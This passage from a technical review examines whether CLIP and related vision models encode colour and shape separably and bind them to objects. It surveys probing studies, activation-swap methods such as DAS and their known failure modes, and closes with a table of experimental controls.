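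CelebA's attributes all describe a person, so the experiment doesn't test whether CLIP separates an attribute from an object. He and colleagues also didn't compare the edited vectors with captions. Colours and objects can also be correlated in photographs. If a researcher fits an eraser to photographs in which fire engines are mostly red, what it erases as "red" will include some of "fire engine". A balanced grid of colours and objects removes this confound, as it does when estimating additive parts.

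## Images with several objects

An image encoder can keep colour and shape apart and still lose track of which colour belongs to which shape. Suppose an embedding is simply the sum of parts for everything in the picture, as the additive hypothesis would have it. Two different pictures then get these embeddings:

- Red cube and blue sphere: m + u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere)
- Blue cube and red sphere: m + u(blue) + u(cube) + u(red) + u(sphere)

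The sums contain the same terms, so the embeddings are identical, and comparing them with captions cannot distinguish the images. Colour is perfectly separable from shape in this code, but the code has no binding, meaning it does not record which colour belongs to which shape.

The four-unit code from the introduction, by contrast, gives the two pictures different embeddings. Its units stand for red cube, red sphere, blue cube and blue sphere, so adding the vectors of the two objects in each picture gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for the first and (0, 1, 1, 0) for the second. Their difference, (1, −1, −1, 1), is the interaction direction that interfered with the colour swaps. If an embedding is a sum over objects, it can bind colour to shape only through a term of this kind, and that term makes the correct colour edit depend on the shape.

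Keeping the objects in separate places avoids the conflict. Each object has its own patch tokens, so every token can use an additive code without mixing up the pairs. Lepori and colleagues were able to change one object's colour in fine-tuned CLIP. The embedding could also keep objects separate if two numbers were reserved for the object on the left and two for the object on the right. A red cube to the left of a blue sphere would then be (1, 1, −1, −1), and the mirror image would be (−1, −1, 1, 1).

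This code is hard to match with captions, though. "Red cube and blue sphere" should score higher than "blue cube and red sphere" on both of those images, and lower on (−1, 1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), which show the other pairing. Each pair of images averages to zero, and CLIP's score is a dot product, so any caption's average score on each pair is also zero. The first caption therefore can't score higher on average for one pair and lower for the other.

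### An argument that CLIP's space cannot bind

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no model like CLIP can bind attributes correctly, however good its encoders are. They list four requirements for a space in which images and texts are vectors of length one and cosine similarity is the score. The space should represent basic content, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. They then try to prove that a space meeting the first requirement can't meet any of the others. For binding, the proof goes like this:

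1. A picture of a cube and a sphere should lie close to the vectors of those two objects and far from those of all other objects. Kang and colleagues treat this as a maximisation. They look for the vector z of length one with the largest value of

   z · [i(cube) + i(sphere) − Σ i(other objects)]

   If the object vectors point evenly in all directions, they add up to about zero. The best z is then i(cube) + i(sphere), rescaled to length one.
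2. A red cube should stay close to an ordinary cube and move towards the word "red". They write it as i(red cube) = (1 − δ) i(cube) + p t(red), where t(red) is the text vector, δ is small and p keeps the length at one.
3. Putting the second step into the first gives, for a red cube and a blue sphere, a vector proportional to

   (1 − δ) [i(cube) + i(sphere)] + p t(red) + q t(blue)

   A blue cube and a red sphere give the same vector, as long as each colour word is equally similar to both objects.

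The conclusion follows from these steps, but the stated requirements don't imply the steps. For basic content, Kang and colleagues require only that the picture be more similar to "cube" than to the name of an absent object. Many vectors satisfy that inequality, and the maximisation selects one of them. Kang and colleagues also assume that a colour moves the image vector exactly along the colour's text vector, which they themselves call a strong assumption.

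These choices matter, because a simple code meets all the conditions that Kang and colleagues set for basic content and binding. It gives every object, every colour and every colour-object pair its own perpendicular direction. A red cube is 1 unit of "cube", 0.5 of "red" and 0.5 of the pair direction "red cube", and a scene is the sum of its objects' vectors, rescaled. A red cube has a similarity of 0.67 to a blue cube and 0.17 to a red sphere, so images of the same object stay closest together. The two scenes with exchanged colours have a similarity of 0.83, so they are distinct. A real embedding has too few dimensions to give every pair a perpendicular direction, but the binding condition only requires that the two scenes not coincide, and directions that differ without being perpendicular are enough for that.

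Kang and colleagues simulated a colour shift that includes a random extra vector and found that the two scenes still had a similarity of about 1. But their own condition requires a similarity below 1, and even a small difference can determine which of two captions matches an image better if the captions differ along the same direction. Their argument therefore shows that an additive embedding can't bind attributes to objects, but it doesn't rule out binding in embeddings with a pair-specific part.

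They also infer that retraining, fine-tuning or re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can't fix the problem. Their supporting experiments test spatial relations, where both CLIP fine-tuned on their synthetic images and a small network trained to score pairs of embeddings stayed close to chance.

Their own remedy avoids the single vector by comparing every text token with every patch token and scoring the resulting map with a small convolutional network. This raised accuracy from 20.2% to 39.9% on a benchmark of coloured shapes, where guessing gives 25%, and from 63.1% to 95.7% on a test of objects in natural colours. The gains suggest that the tokens hold useful information that CLIP's usual score misses. This is not an intervention, though, because the activations are left unchanged.

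### Pairings that a probe can read and captions miss

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested whether the pairings are missing from CLIP's embeddings or whether CLIP's comparison of images with text fails to use them. They used OpenAI's Large model as released and three sets of computer-generated images, each showing two objects:

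- CLEVR has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, at random positions.
- PUG:SPAR has pairs of animals. The left one is always blue or covered in grass, and the right one is always red or made of stone, so a probe could work out the attribute from the animal's position.
- PUG:SPARE, which the researchers made to remove this shortcut, has 12 kinds of animal in eight colours, with colour independent of position.

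In the caption test, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. For the image test, the researchers trained a separate linear probe for each object. The cube probe, for example, was trained to predict the cube's colour from the image embedding, whatever else was in the picture. They also trained a linear map, described below, on the text embeddings.

| Images | Choosing the caption, CLIP as released | Probe on the image embedding | Choosing the caption, with the linear map |
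|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56% | 96% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR | 51% | 99% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 94% |

The probe and map scores come from test images whose exact pair of coloured objects did not occur in training. On those images alone, released CLIP chose the right caption 58%, 53% and 50% of the time.

The probes' accuracy is far higher than a list of the colours and shapes in each image would allow. Someone who knew the two colours in a PUG:SPARE image but not which object had which would be right half the time. In CLEVR, the objects share a colour in an eighth of the images, so the same person would be right about 56% of the time. When positions vary at random, a linear probe on the left-right code described earlier would do no better. The embedding therefore contains information specific to which colour goes with which object.

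The controls make it less clear how much of this CLIP learned. Koishigarina and colleagues trained an encoder to report which colours are present without linking them to objects. Probes on its image embeddings reached 66% on CLEVR, well below 96% but above 56%, so the embeddings contained some information about pairing although the training did not reward this. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), by the same three researchers, uses a stricter baseline, an untrained encoder. A probe on that encoder's image embeddings identified the objects in a scene with 71% accuracy, compared with 96% for CLIP's Base model. Much of what a probe can read may therefore come from the images and the architecture.

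When Koishigarina and colleagues added objects to the CLEVR scenes, the probes' accuracy on image embeddings fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in the most crowded scenes, which had up to ten. Part of the drop reflects stricter scoring, because a probe had to predict every colour correctly when a shape appeared more than once.

Another test uses a search task from psychology. Each image contains green spheres and red cubes, and half of the images also include one red sphere. A linear classifier trained on 800 image embeddings for each number of objects detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. Captions did no better than chance, and neither did a classifier on an untrained CLIP. Exact counts of each color and shape could also solve this task without pairing them, since red objects outnumber cubes by one only when the red sphere is present. With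 35 objects, that would take very precise counting, so pairing is the more likely explanation in crowded images.

### A linear map on the text side

If the image embedding contains the pairings, a different set of text vectors might be able to use them. Koishigarina and colleagues left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and trained one matrix A to transform the text embeddings:

score = i · (A t)

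Here i is the image embedding and t is the text embedding. A has 589,824 trainable parameters and starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the text embedding unchanged. Training raises the score of each image with its own caption and lowers its score with other captions, including the same caption with its attributes swapped. Training A brought accuracy at choosing between captions close to that of the probes. Fine-tuning all of CLIP gave 100% accuracy on all three sets.

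These results contradict the claim that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings or fine-tuning the model can't help with binding. If two scenes that differ only in which object has which attribute had the same embedding, no matrix could separate them. After either change, the model still compares one image vector with one text vector.

To see what the map changes, the researchers also trained probes on the text embeddings and compared their weights with those of the image probes. Applying the map raised the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights from 0.20 to 0.75 on CLEVR, from 0.18 to 0.78 on PUG:SPAR and from 0.09 to 0.65 on PUG:SPARE. CLIP as released thus seems to encode the pairings in both embeddings but along largely different directions, so the information has little effect on the score. The introduction's example of a colour direction perpendicular to every text vector is an extreme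 case of this.

Training the map changes only the text embeddings and leaves CLIP's image activations as they were. The same score can be written as (Aᵀ i) · t, which applies the matrix to the image embedding instead, and the researchers got similar results when they trained it that way. But this applies one fixed transformation to every image. It doesn't change a red cube's color to blue or test what happens to the cube. The gain shows that a linear comparison can use the pairings of attributes and objects, which released CLIP's own comparison barely uses.

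The map also doesn't learn a general rule for binding. In the tests above, every coloured object had appeared in training, though a brown cube might have been with a blue sphere in training and with a red cylinder in the test. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained the map on an older dataset of coloured shapes that keeps some pairs, such as brown cubes, out of training. Accuracy on those pairs was 1.29%. When they reshuffled the dataset so that every pair appeared in training, accuracy was 94.3%. The 1.29% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the map learned to favour captions with familiar pairs.

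Gains on photographs were smaller. The researchers trained a map for the Base model on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. On ARO, a benchmark that includes captions with swapped words, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% for attributes and from 63% to 82% for relations. Some of this improvement may not depend on the picture, because the false captions in training had shuffled nouns and adjectives. Shuffling often makes a caption nonsensical, and a map can learn to give such text a low score with any image. The map also lowered CLIP's accuracy at ordinary classification on ImageNet from 56% to 46%.

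### Editing one object in a scene

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* goes further and edits CLIP's final image embeddings. Its main edit changes one property of one object in a two-object scene, for example by turning the red cube blue:

z_new = z − u(red cube) + u(blue cube)

Here u(red cube) is the average embedding of all scenes that contain a red cube. The edit counts as successful if the new vector lies closest to the embedding of a real scene with a blue cube and the original second object. This measures cause and isolation together, because an edit that also changed the second object would put the vector closest to the wrong scene. A separate measure is whether probes recognise the intended objects.

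| Images | Closest scene is the intended one | Probes recognise the intended objects |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 100% | 98% |
| CLEVR with flat shapes | 99% | 98% |
| PUG:SPARE | 86% | 94% |

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* also reports a version for CLEVR that takes the object vectors from single-object images. This version still found the intended scene 97% of the time, but the probes' accuracy fell to 86%. For PUG:SPARE, estimating a separate vector for each object at each position raised the share of correct scenes from 86% to 94%.

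These interventions on released CLIP show that an edit can change one object in a scene while leaving the other largely the same. They are weaker evidence that CLIP keeps colour and shape separate. The edit replaces a vector for red cubes with one for blue cubes, which has to be computed from pictures of blue cubes, rather than exchanging only a "red" part for a "blue" part. The four-unit code would therefore pass this test perfectly. The measures also don't include CLIP's own choice of caption, so an edit could succeed here even if CLIP still chose captions at chance.

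In another experiment, the researchers estimated one vector for each colour and each kind of object, subtracted those that applied to each scene from its embedding, and trained new probes on what was left. They did the same with the vectors for whole objects.

| What they subtracted from CLIP's image embedding | Recognising single properties | Recognising whole objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | 96% |
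| Vectors for the properties | 5% | 85% |
| Vectors for the whole objects | 2% | 1% |
| Vectors for the wrong properties | 99% | 97% |
| Vectors for the wrong objects | 86% | 92% |

If a code has one unit for each combination of colour and object, a probe can still recognise a red cube when no linear probe can recognise red. With eight colours and 12 kinds of animal, such a code has 96 units. Subtracting the average effects of colour and animal leaves the correct unit at about 0.80 and no other unit above about 0.01, so a probe can still easily identify the combination. But the average activations are now the same for every colour, so a linear probe cannot identify the colour.

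CLIP's embedding therefore contains a part specific to the combination, as well as parts for single properties. In PUG:SPARE, sums of property vectors explained up to 71% of the variance in the image embeddings, and sums of object vectors explained up to 84%. The combination part seems to be fairly small but essential for telling which colour goes with which object. However, the untrained encoder showed a similar pattern. Its object recognition fell only from 71% to 66% after the same subtraction, so such a part can exist without training.

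### Combinations that follow no simple rule

A model could compute the combination part for "blue cube" from a vector for blue and a vector for cube, using one rule for all pairs. Both encoders could then learn the same rule, and captions would match images even for new pairs.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* looks for such a rule in CLIP by training a small network to predict a scene's embedding from the identities of its colours and objects. The training scenes use between 10% and 90% of the possible coloured objects, and the test scenes use only the others. Probes trained on real embeddings are then run on the predicted ones. They recognised single properties with more than 80% accuracy once training covered more than 30% of the possible coloured objects, but their accuracy for whole objects never exceeded 20% on CLIP's image embeddings, even with the widest network. Two other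 prediction methods, both based on decision trees, gave similar results.

The researchers also tried a multiplicative probe, which assumes a particular rule. For two objects that each have a colour and a shape, it predicts

embedding = sum of four property vectors + product of four further property vectors

The probe's sum represents the individual properties, and its product gives each combination of properties its own vector. The product multiplies the vectors entry by entry, using different vectors for the first and second object. On CLIP, the probe recovered individual properties, but its accuracy on whole objects was near zero. The results were the same on DINOv2.

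The failure could mean that CLIP stores familiar combinations case by case, or that it uses a rule too complicated for these methods to find. The researchers acknowledge that what they count as complex depends on the prediction method. Either possibility would explain why the map on the text embeddings failed on pairs it was not trained on.

They then showed that a model can learn a simple rule. They trained pairs of small transformers from scratch with a CLIP-like loss, on scenes written as sequences of symbols instead of pixels. With 125,000 possible objects, the models recognized unseen objects less often than chance when training covered 30% of the possible objects, and almost perfectly when it covered 40%. Across about 500 such models, the better a model handled new objects, the better the multiplicative probe tended to predict that model. These models also compare single vectors by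 cosine similarity, so their success is further evidence that this kind of comparison doesn't make the task impossible in general.

Under a product rule, as with the four-unit code, swapping a fixed subspace can't correct the product term. An edit from red to blue could instead divide that term by the vector for red and multiply it by the vector for blue, provided no entry in the red vector is zero. A subspace swap would then fail because it is the wrong type of edit. The multiplicative probe failed on CLIP, so there is currently no such method for editing its embeddings.

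### Which patches belong together

Binding might be easier to find before CLIP compresses the image into one vector. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether two patch tokens reveal that they belong to the same object. They trained a probe on pairs of patches from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with every object outlined:

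probability of "same object" = σ(xᵀ W y + b)

Here x and y are the two patch tokens, W is a learned symmetric matrix, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies entries of one token by entries of the other, much as attention does. In tests on DINOv2, this probe worked much better than one that only adds up the tokens' entries.

| Encoder | Best accuracy at any layer | Above always answering "different" |
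|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Large | 90.2% | 17.6 points |
| Trained on ImageNet labels, Large | 84.2% | 11.6 points |
| CLIP, Large | 82.9% | 10.3 points |
| MAE, Large | 76.3% | 3.7 points |

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. A simple rule that thresholds the distance between two patch embeddings is right 77.2% of the time, less than six points below CLIP. CLIP's best result came about two thirds of the way through the network.

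Li and colleagues edited activations only in DINOv2. At layer 18, they took the part of each token that the probe uses and shuffled it among the patches of an image. They retrained a linear layer to outline the objects, and the overlap between its outlines and the true ones fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. DINOv2's training loss also rose. For CLIP, the evidence comes from the probe alone, so it doesn't show that later layers use the grouping.

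Grouping patches is also only part of binding. Keeping the cube's patches together could help CLIP attach red to the cube, but the probe doesn't test for colour, and the class token may lose the grouping when it gathers information from the patches. In a test picture with two identical red cars, DINOv2's middle layers represented the cars separately, while its later layers increasingly grouped them together. If CLIP did the same, an edit to one object would have to come before the later layers merged the two.

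### Edits beyond an object's own patches

Generative vision-language models don't face the same bottleneck, because their language model can read many image tokens instead of a single embedding, but this doesn't guarantee good binding. Koishigarina and colleagues note that earlier researchers found that LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's Large model as its image encoder, performed poorly on the search task. A linear classifier can find the red sphere in CLIP's own embedding, so LLaVA's poor performance may come from how it uses the encoder's output.

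Since these models keep the image tokens, researchers can swap them to find where the model stores information about each object. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding* (2026) swaps the objects' tokens both alone and together with the background around them. Comparing the two tests the assumption behind many edits that all the model's information about an object is in the patches that cover it. If including the background makes a swap more effective, some of the relevant information lies outside those patches.

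Two studies suggest that encoders move information this way. Lepori and colleagues suspected that fine-tuned CLIP does. Li and colleagues found that later layers of DINOv2 give high attention weights to some pairs of patches that their probe assigned to different objects, and they suspect that the network reuses background patches for its own computations.

An edit confined to a cube's patches can fail even if the encoder keeps colour and shape separate, because a background token may already hold a copy of "red" that later layers may use. The edit could also leave the model with two conflicting colours for one object. Repeating the edit on the cube and background together, and then on the background alone, would help to locate such copies.

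Swapping the background tokens as well may change more than the object's colour, because they may also carry its position or information about its neighbours. If CLIP's answer changes from "red cube" to "blue cube" only when the background is swapped too, the experimenter has to check that the second object and the layout are unchanged. The experimenter also has to check the class token, because it may already contain the old colour before the patches are edited.

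## When a successful edit misleads

Most of the edits described so far count as successful if the model's answer changes as intended. Such a change shows that the edited activation can produce the new answer, but the model may not use the edited directions when it processes ordinary images.

### A swap that works through an unused direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe swaps that change the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, (a, b), where a is −1 for red images and 1 for blue ones, and b is 0 for every image. Later layers read only b, so the model's answer doesn't depend on the colour information in this activation.

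Now take a red base image, (−1, 0), and a blue source image, (1, 0), and swap along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

1. The base has a component of −1/√2 along v, and the source has 1/√2.
2. The difference is √2, and multiplying it by v gives (1, 1).
3. Adding this to the base gives (0, 1).

Later layers now receive b = 1, which no image produces. If that value happens to push the answer towards "blue", the swap looks like a successful colour edit. Swapping either a or b alone would do nothing, because b is the same in both images and no later layer uses a. But when the swap is along v, the difference in a changes b. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like a "causally disconnected" and one like b "dormant". DAS can find mixtures of the two because it searches for any subspace that changes the answer as intended.

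Makelov and colleagues expect such mixtures mainly among the hidden units of a transformer's two-layer networks. In GPT-2 Small, a language model, each of these networks has 3,072 hidden units and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 directions have no effect on the network's output. The same is true of CLIP's Base model, whose networks are the same size. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the token vectors between the transformer's layers instead, since everything a layer adds to a token must pass through them. Lepori and colleagues edited vectors of this kind when they swapped colours and shapes.

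Testing CLIP's final embedding with only a few captions carries a similar risk. A choice among four captions depends on at most four directions of the embedding, so in a Base model at least 508 of the 512 dimensions are disconnected from the result, and colour could vary along any of them.

### The experiments on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues had GPT-2 Small predict the recipient's name in sentences where one of two named people hands something to the other. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order in which the names first appear. Each swap copied the activation's value along this direction between two sentences that differed only in that order, to try to make the model predict the wrong name.

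They ran the search in the hidden units of layer 8 and in the token vector after layer 8. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name the swap removed, on a log-odds scale where values above 100% mean that the average preference reversed. They also measured the share of answers that changed to the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Hidden units: preference removed | Hidden units: answers changed | Token vector: preference removed | Token vector: answers changed |
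|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that later steps read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part that they don't read | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

For the token vector, "later steps" means three attention heads that earlier research had linked to the task.

Most of the effect in the hidden units disappears when the unread part is removed. Replacing the whole activation there slightly strengthens the preference for the correct name, so the layer as a whole doesn't seem to supply the information. Neither problem occurs with the token vector. The researchers also replaced the small network's weights with random numbers and found a direction in the hidden units with an even stronger effect, so the existence of such a direction is weak evidence of what that network learned.

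In a second experiment, on the larger GPT-2 XL, swapping activations along a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Swapping only the part of that direction that the rest of the model uses again made the effect disappear.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Real activations also vary along directions that don't affect the model's output, so a direction the model does use will usually have a component with no effect. Removing that component can make the direction look as if the model doesn't use it.

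Wu and colleagues use a small network from the original paper as their example. For an input x, its hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the input to the output, so swapping its value from x = 5 into x = 1 correctly gives 5. The part of this unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they swapped along that vector, they got only 1.8, so the test would reject the unit even though it carries the input to the output.

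This result depends on the vector having a length of 0.45, whereas the swap formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the same swap gives hidden units of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. But a mixture of the first two units, which Makelov and colleagues consider illusory, also passes the rescaled test. The output is a single number that depends on only one direction, so both candidates have the same readable part after rescaling. This network therefore can't show whether the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones.

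Wu and colleagues' objections to the evidence from GPT-2 are stronger. The direction in the hidden units changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. They also criticise the log-odds measure because half the preference for the correct name can disappear without changing the answer, as when its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share one signal, so three with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

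In the Eiffel Tower experiment, each direction was learned from a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, so it may not work for any other fact. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

The dispute is partly about whether an unused route counts as part of how a model works. The test for CLIP is whether colour and shape are separate on the routes that real images use, so the swap in the (a, b) example would be a false success however that dispute is settled. A learned direction shouldn't fail just because some of it is unread, but it is suspect if nearly all of its effect depends on the unread part, especially if replacing the whole activation has no effect.

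### Maps that can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine what happens if any reversible function φ can replace the rotation in DAS:

h_new = φ⁻¹[(1 − m) ⊙ φ(h_base) + m ⊙ φ(h_source)]

They prove that for any network and any algorithm, some φ makes all the swaps succeed, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as digital images are.
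- At every layer, different inputs give different activations.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The four-unit code from the introduction shows why so much freedom is a problem. No linear swap can change colour correctly in that code for every base and source. But φ could translate the red cube's (1, 0, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 0, 0), with colour in the first position and shape in the second, and translate the other three objects in the same way. Swapping the first number and translating back would then work every time, even when the source differs from the base in both properties. Calling the code "separable" would be meaningless, because the separation comes from φ, which acts as a lookup table.

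Sutter and colleagues tested this with reversible neural networks as φ. One task, which Geiger and colleagues had also used, was to compare two pairs of items. In a small trained network, swap accuracy fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear ones. With non-linear maps, accuracy exceeded 80% even in networks with random weights.

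They also tested Pythia language models on predicting a recipient's name. In a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect swap accuracy before training and at every stage of it, even though the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. The match is therefore possible in practice even without the fifth assumption.

The theorem doesn't apply if φ has to be linear. In the same Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. A high score with a linear map is therefore better evidence that the model has learned something relevant. But requiring a linear map assumes the model stores the property linearly, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring that assumption. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task,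 and the original DAS experiments showed that rotations can raise swap accuracy in wide networks with random weights.

Testing on new cases is another safeguard. When the test sentences used names that did not appear in the search, the non-linear map's accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but not that a search on limited data will find one that generalises.

Lepori and colleagues used rotations for their swaps in fine-tuned CLIP, so the theorem doesn't directly undermine those results. The theorem would matter if someone found that a linear swap failed in CLIP and then tried increasingly flexible maps until one worked.

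### Activations that no image produces

A swap can also combine parts that never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives an example in which all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1. If the first coordinate comes from the source (1, 0) and the second from the base (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The paper proves that coordinate swaps always stay within the normal range only if every combination of the coordinates' normal values is itself normal.

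The additive code for colour and shape meets this condition. Its activations are the four corners of a square, and each swap moves one corner to another. In the four-unit code, swapping the red cube's colour gives (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is at a distance of 1 from the real blue cube, the red cube and the blue sphere. Measuring the distance between an edited activation and the real one can therefore help distinguish the two codes.

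The researchers measured the problem in Llama-based language models using three common edits: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS. They compared sets of activations using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three edits, the edited activations were farther from real activations than two sets of real activations were from each other.

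An unusual activation can be harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a number, an unusual size makes no difference. But an unusual activation can mislead if it switches on units that stay off for real inputs. The researchers built a network that answers "A" if the total output of three hidden units is positive. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to two activations from class B changed both answers to "A". In one case, the change came entirely from the third unit, which is off for every real example of either class.

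An edit can also give the right answer in one context and a wrong one in another. In an extended version of the network with an additional input, the same edited activation gave "A" for some values of that input and a third class, "C", for others. Real activations would not have produced "C" at those values. Similarly, an edit to CLIP's activations might pass a test with four captions but fail when the captions include other objects or materials.

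The proposed remedy adds a term to the loss when searching for the subspace. For each swap, the researchers average real activations that have the values the edited one should have. If the swap should turn a red cube blue, for example, the target would be the average activation for real blue cubes. The additional term is

½ ‖h_new − h_target‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h_target)

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight reduced the distance from real activations without lowering swap accuracy. The researchers also made an artificial dataset with ten classes. There they replaced the usual loss with this term and applied it only to the subspaces that carry the relevant properties. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and swap accuracy rose from 99.7% to 99.9%. The subspaces worked better on classes that were left out of the search, and differences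 in distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes. The researchers caution that a smaller distance reduces the risk of an unused route but doesn't rule one out.

### Controls for a successful edit

Each control in the table addresses a different way a colour swap in CLIP could succeed for the wrong reason. The example is a swap that should turn a red cube into a blue cube.

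| Possible reason for the success | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The swap uses a route that real images don't | Swap only the part that later layers read, and separately swap the whole activation | Neither has much effect |
| Any subspace of that size would work | Swap random subspaces of equal size | They score about as well |
| The search can impose the answer on any network | Run the same search on a randomly initialised model | The score is still high |
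| The search has memorised its examples | Leave all swaps that should produce a blue cube out of the search, then test on them | The score falls on these swaps |
| The swap copies the whole source object | Use source images that differ in both colour and shape, such as a blue sphere | CLIP answers "blue sphere" |
| The edited activation is unlike any real one | Measure its distance from activations for real blue cubes | It lies further away than real blue cubes lie from each other |

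No single control is enough. The swap in the (a, b) example would work for held-out pairs and for sources of any shape, because it adds the same amount to b each time, but the first and last controls would expose it.

Random subspaces are a useful control for deletions but a weak one for learned swaps. Ten random directions in a 768-number token contain on average 1.3% of the squared difference between two activations, so swapping them will rarely change an answer. Running DAS on a randomly initialised model is a stricter control because DAS has the same freedom to fit a subspace there. Lepori and colleagues' model without pretraining isn't such a control, because they trained it on the task.

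When a swap is meant to turn red cubes into blue cubes, the distance check has to compare the edited activations with those of real blue cubes. If the swap produced activations typical of blue spheres instead, a comparison with activations for all images would miss the error, because those activations are normal.

### What a failed edit leaves open

CLIP may keep colour and shape separate even if an edit fails to change colour without changing shape. The edit may have come at the wrong layer. In fine-tuned CLIP, colour swaps stopped working at about the point where the model had compared the objects. An edit would also fail if it came before the property had reached the chosen token.

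The edit may also cover too small a part of the model. In GPT-2 Small, Wu and colleagues searched each attention head in layer 8 separately for the order of the names, and swap accuracy was 0% for every head. The two most important heads together stayed below 20%. A direction in the attention output of the whole layer reached about 48%, and one in the token vector after that layer reached about 70%. Testing only single heads would have wrongly suggested that the layer contains no usable information about name order. A failed colour edit in one of CLIP's heads is inconclusive for the same reason.

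Sometimes an edit fails because the search was inadequate. When Sutter and colleagues tried to swap the identity of the first item in the comparison task, accuracy stayed around 50% for all their maps, including the non-linear ones. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but that the map φ didn't have enough capacity to use it. A rotation may also fail simply because the model stores the property non-linearly.

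Even a correct edit can fail to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues note that the model may hold the same information elsewhere, or that normally inactive components may take over after an edit. An edit can also have an effect that the final answer doesn't show. Editing along their direction in GPT-2's hidden units removed almost half of the model's preference for the correct name but changed few answers. For CLIP, it therefore helps to report the caption scores as well as the winning caption. But if the edit acts along directions that the captions don't use, the scores won't change either, and a test with a trained classifier may be necessary.

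When a colour swap fails, replacing the object's whole activation helps to interpret the failure. If the replacement changes CLIP's answer from "red cube" to "blue sphere", the location of the edit and the output measure are suitable, and the remaining question is whether any part of the activation changes colour alone. If the replacement has no effect, the failed colour swap is not evidence for or against entanglement.

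Suppose colour swaps in CLIP worked when the source had the same shape as the base and failed otherwise, as can happen in the four-unit code. If this pattern held across several layers, and for subspaces that DAS had found using both kinds of source, it would be much better evidence of entanglement than a single failed edit. It would still be evidence only against linear separability at the places tested.
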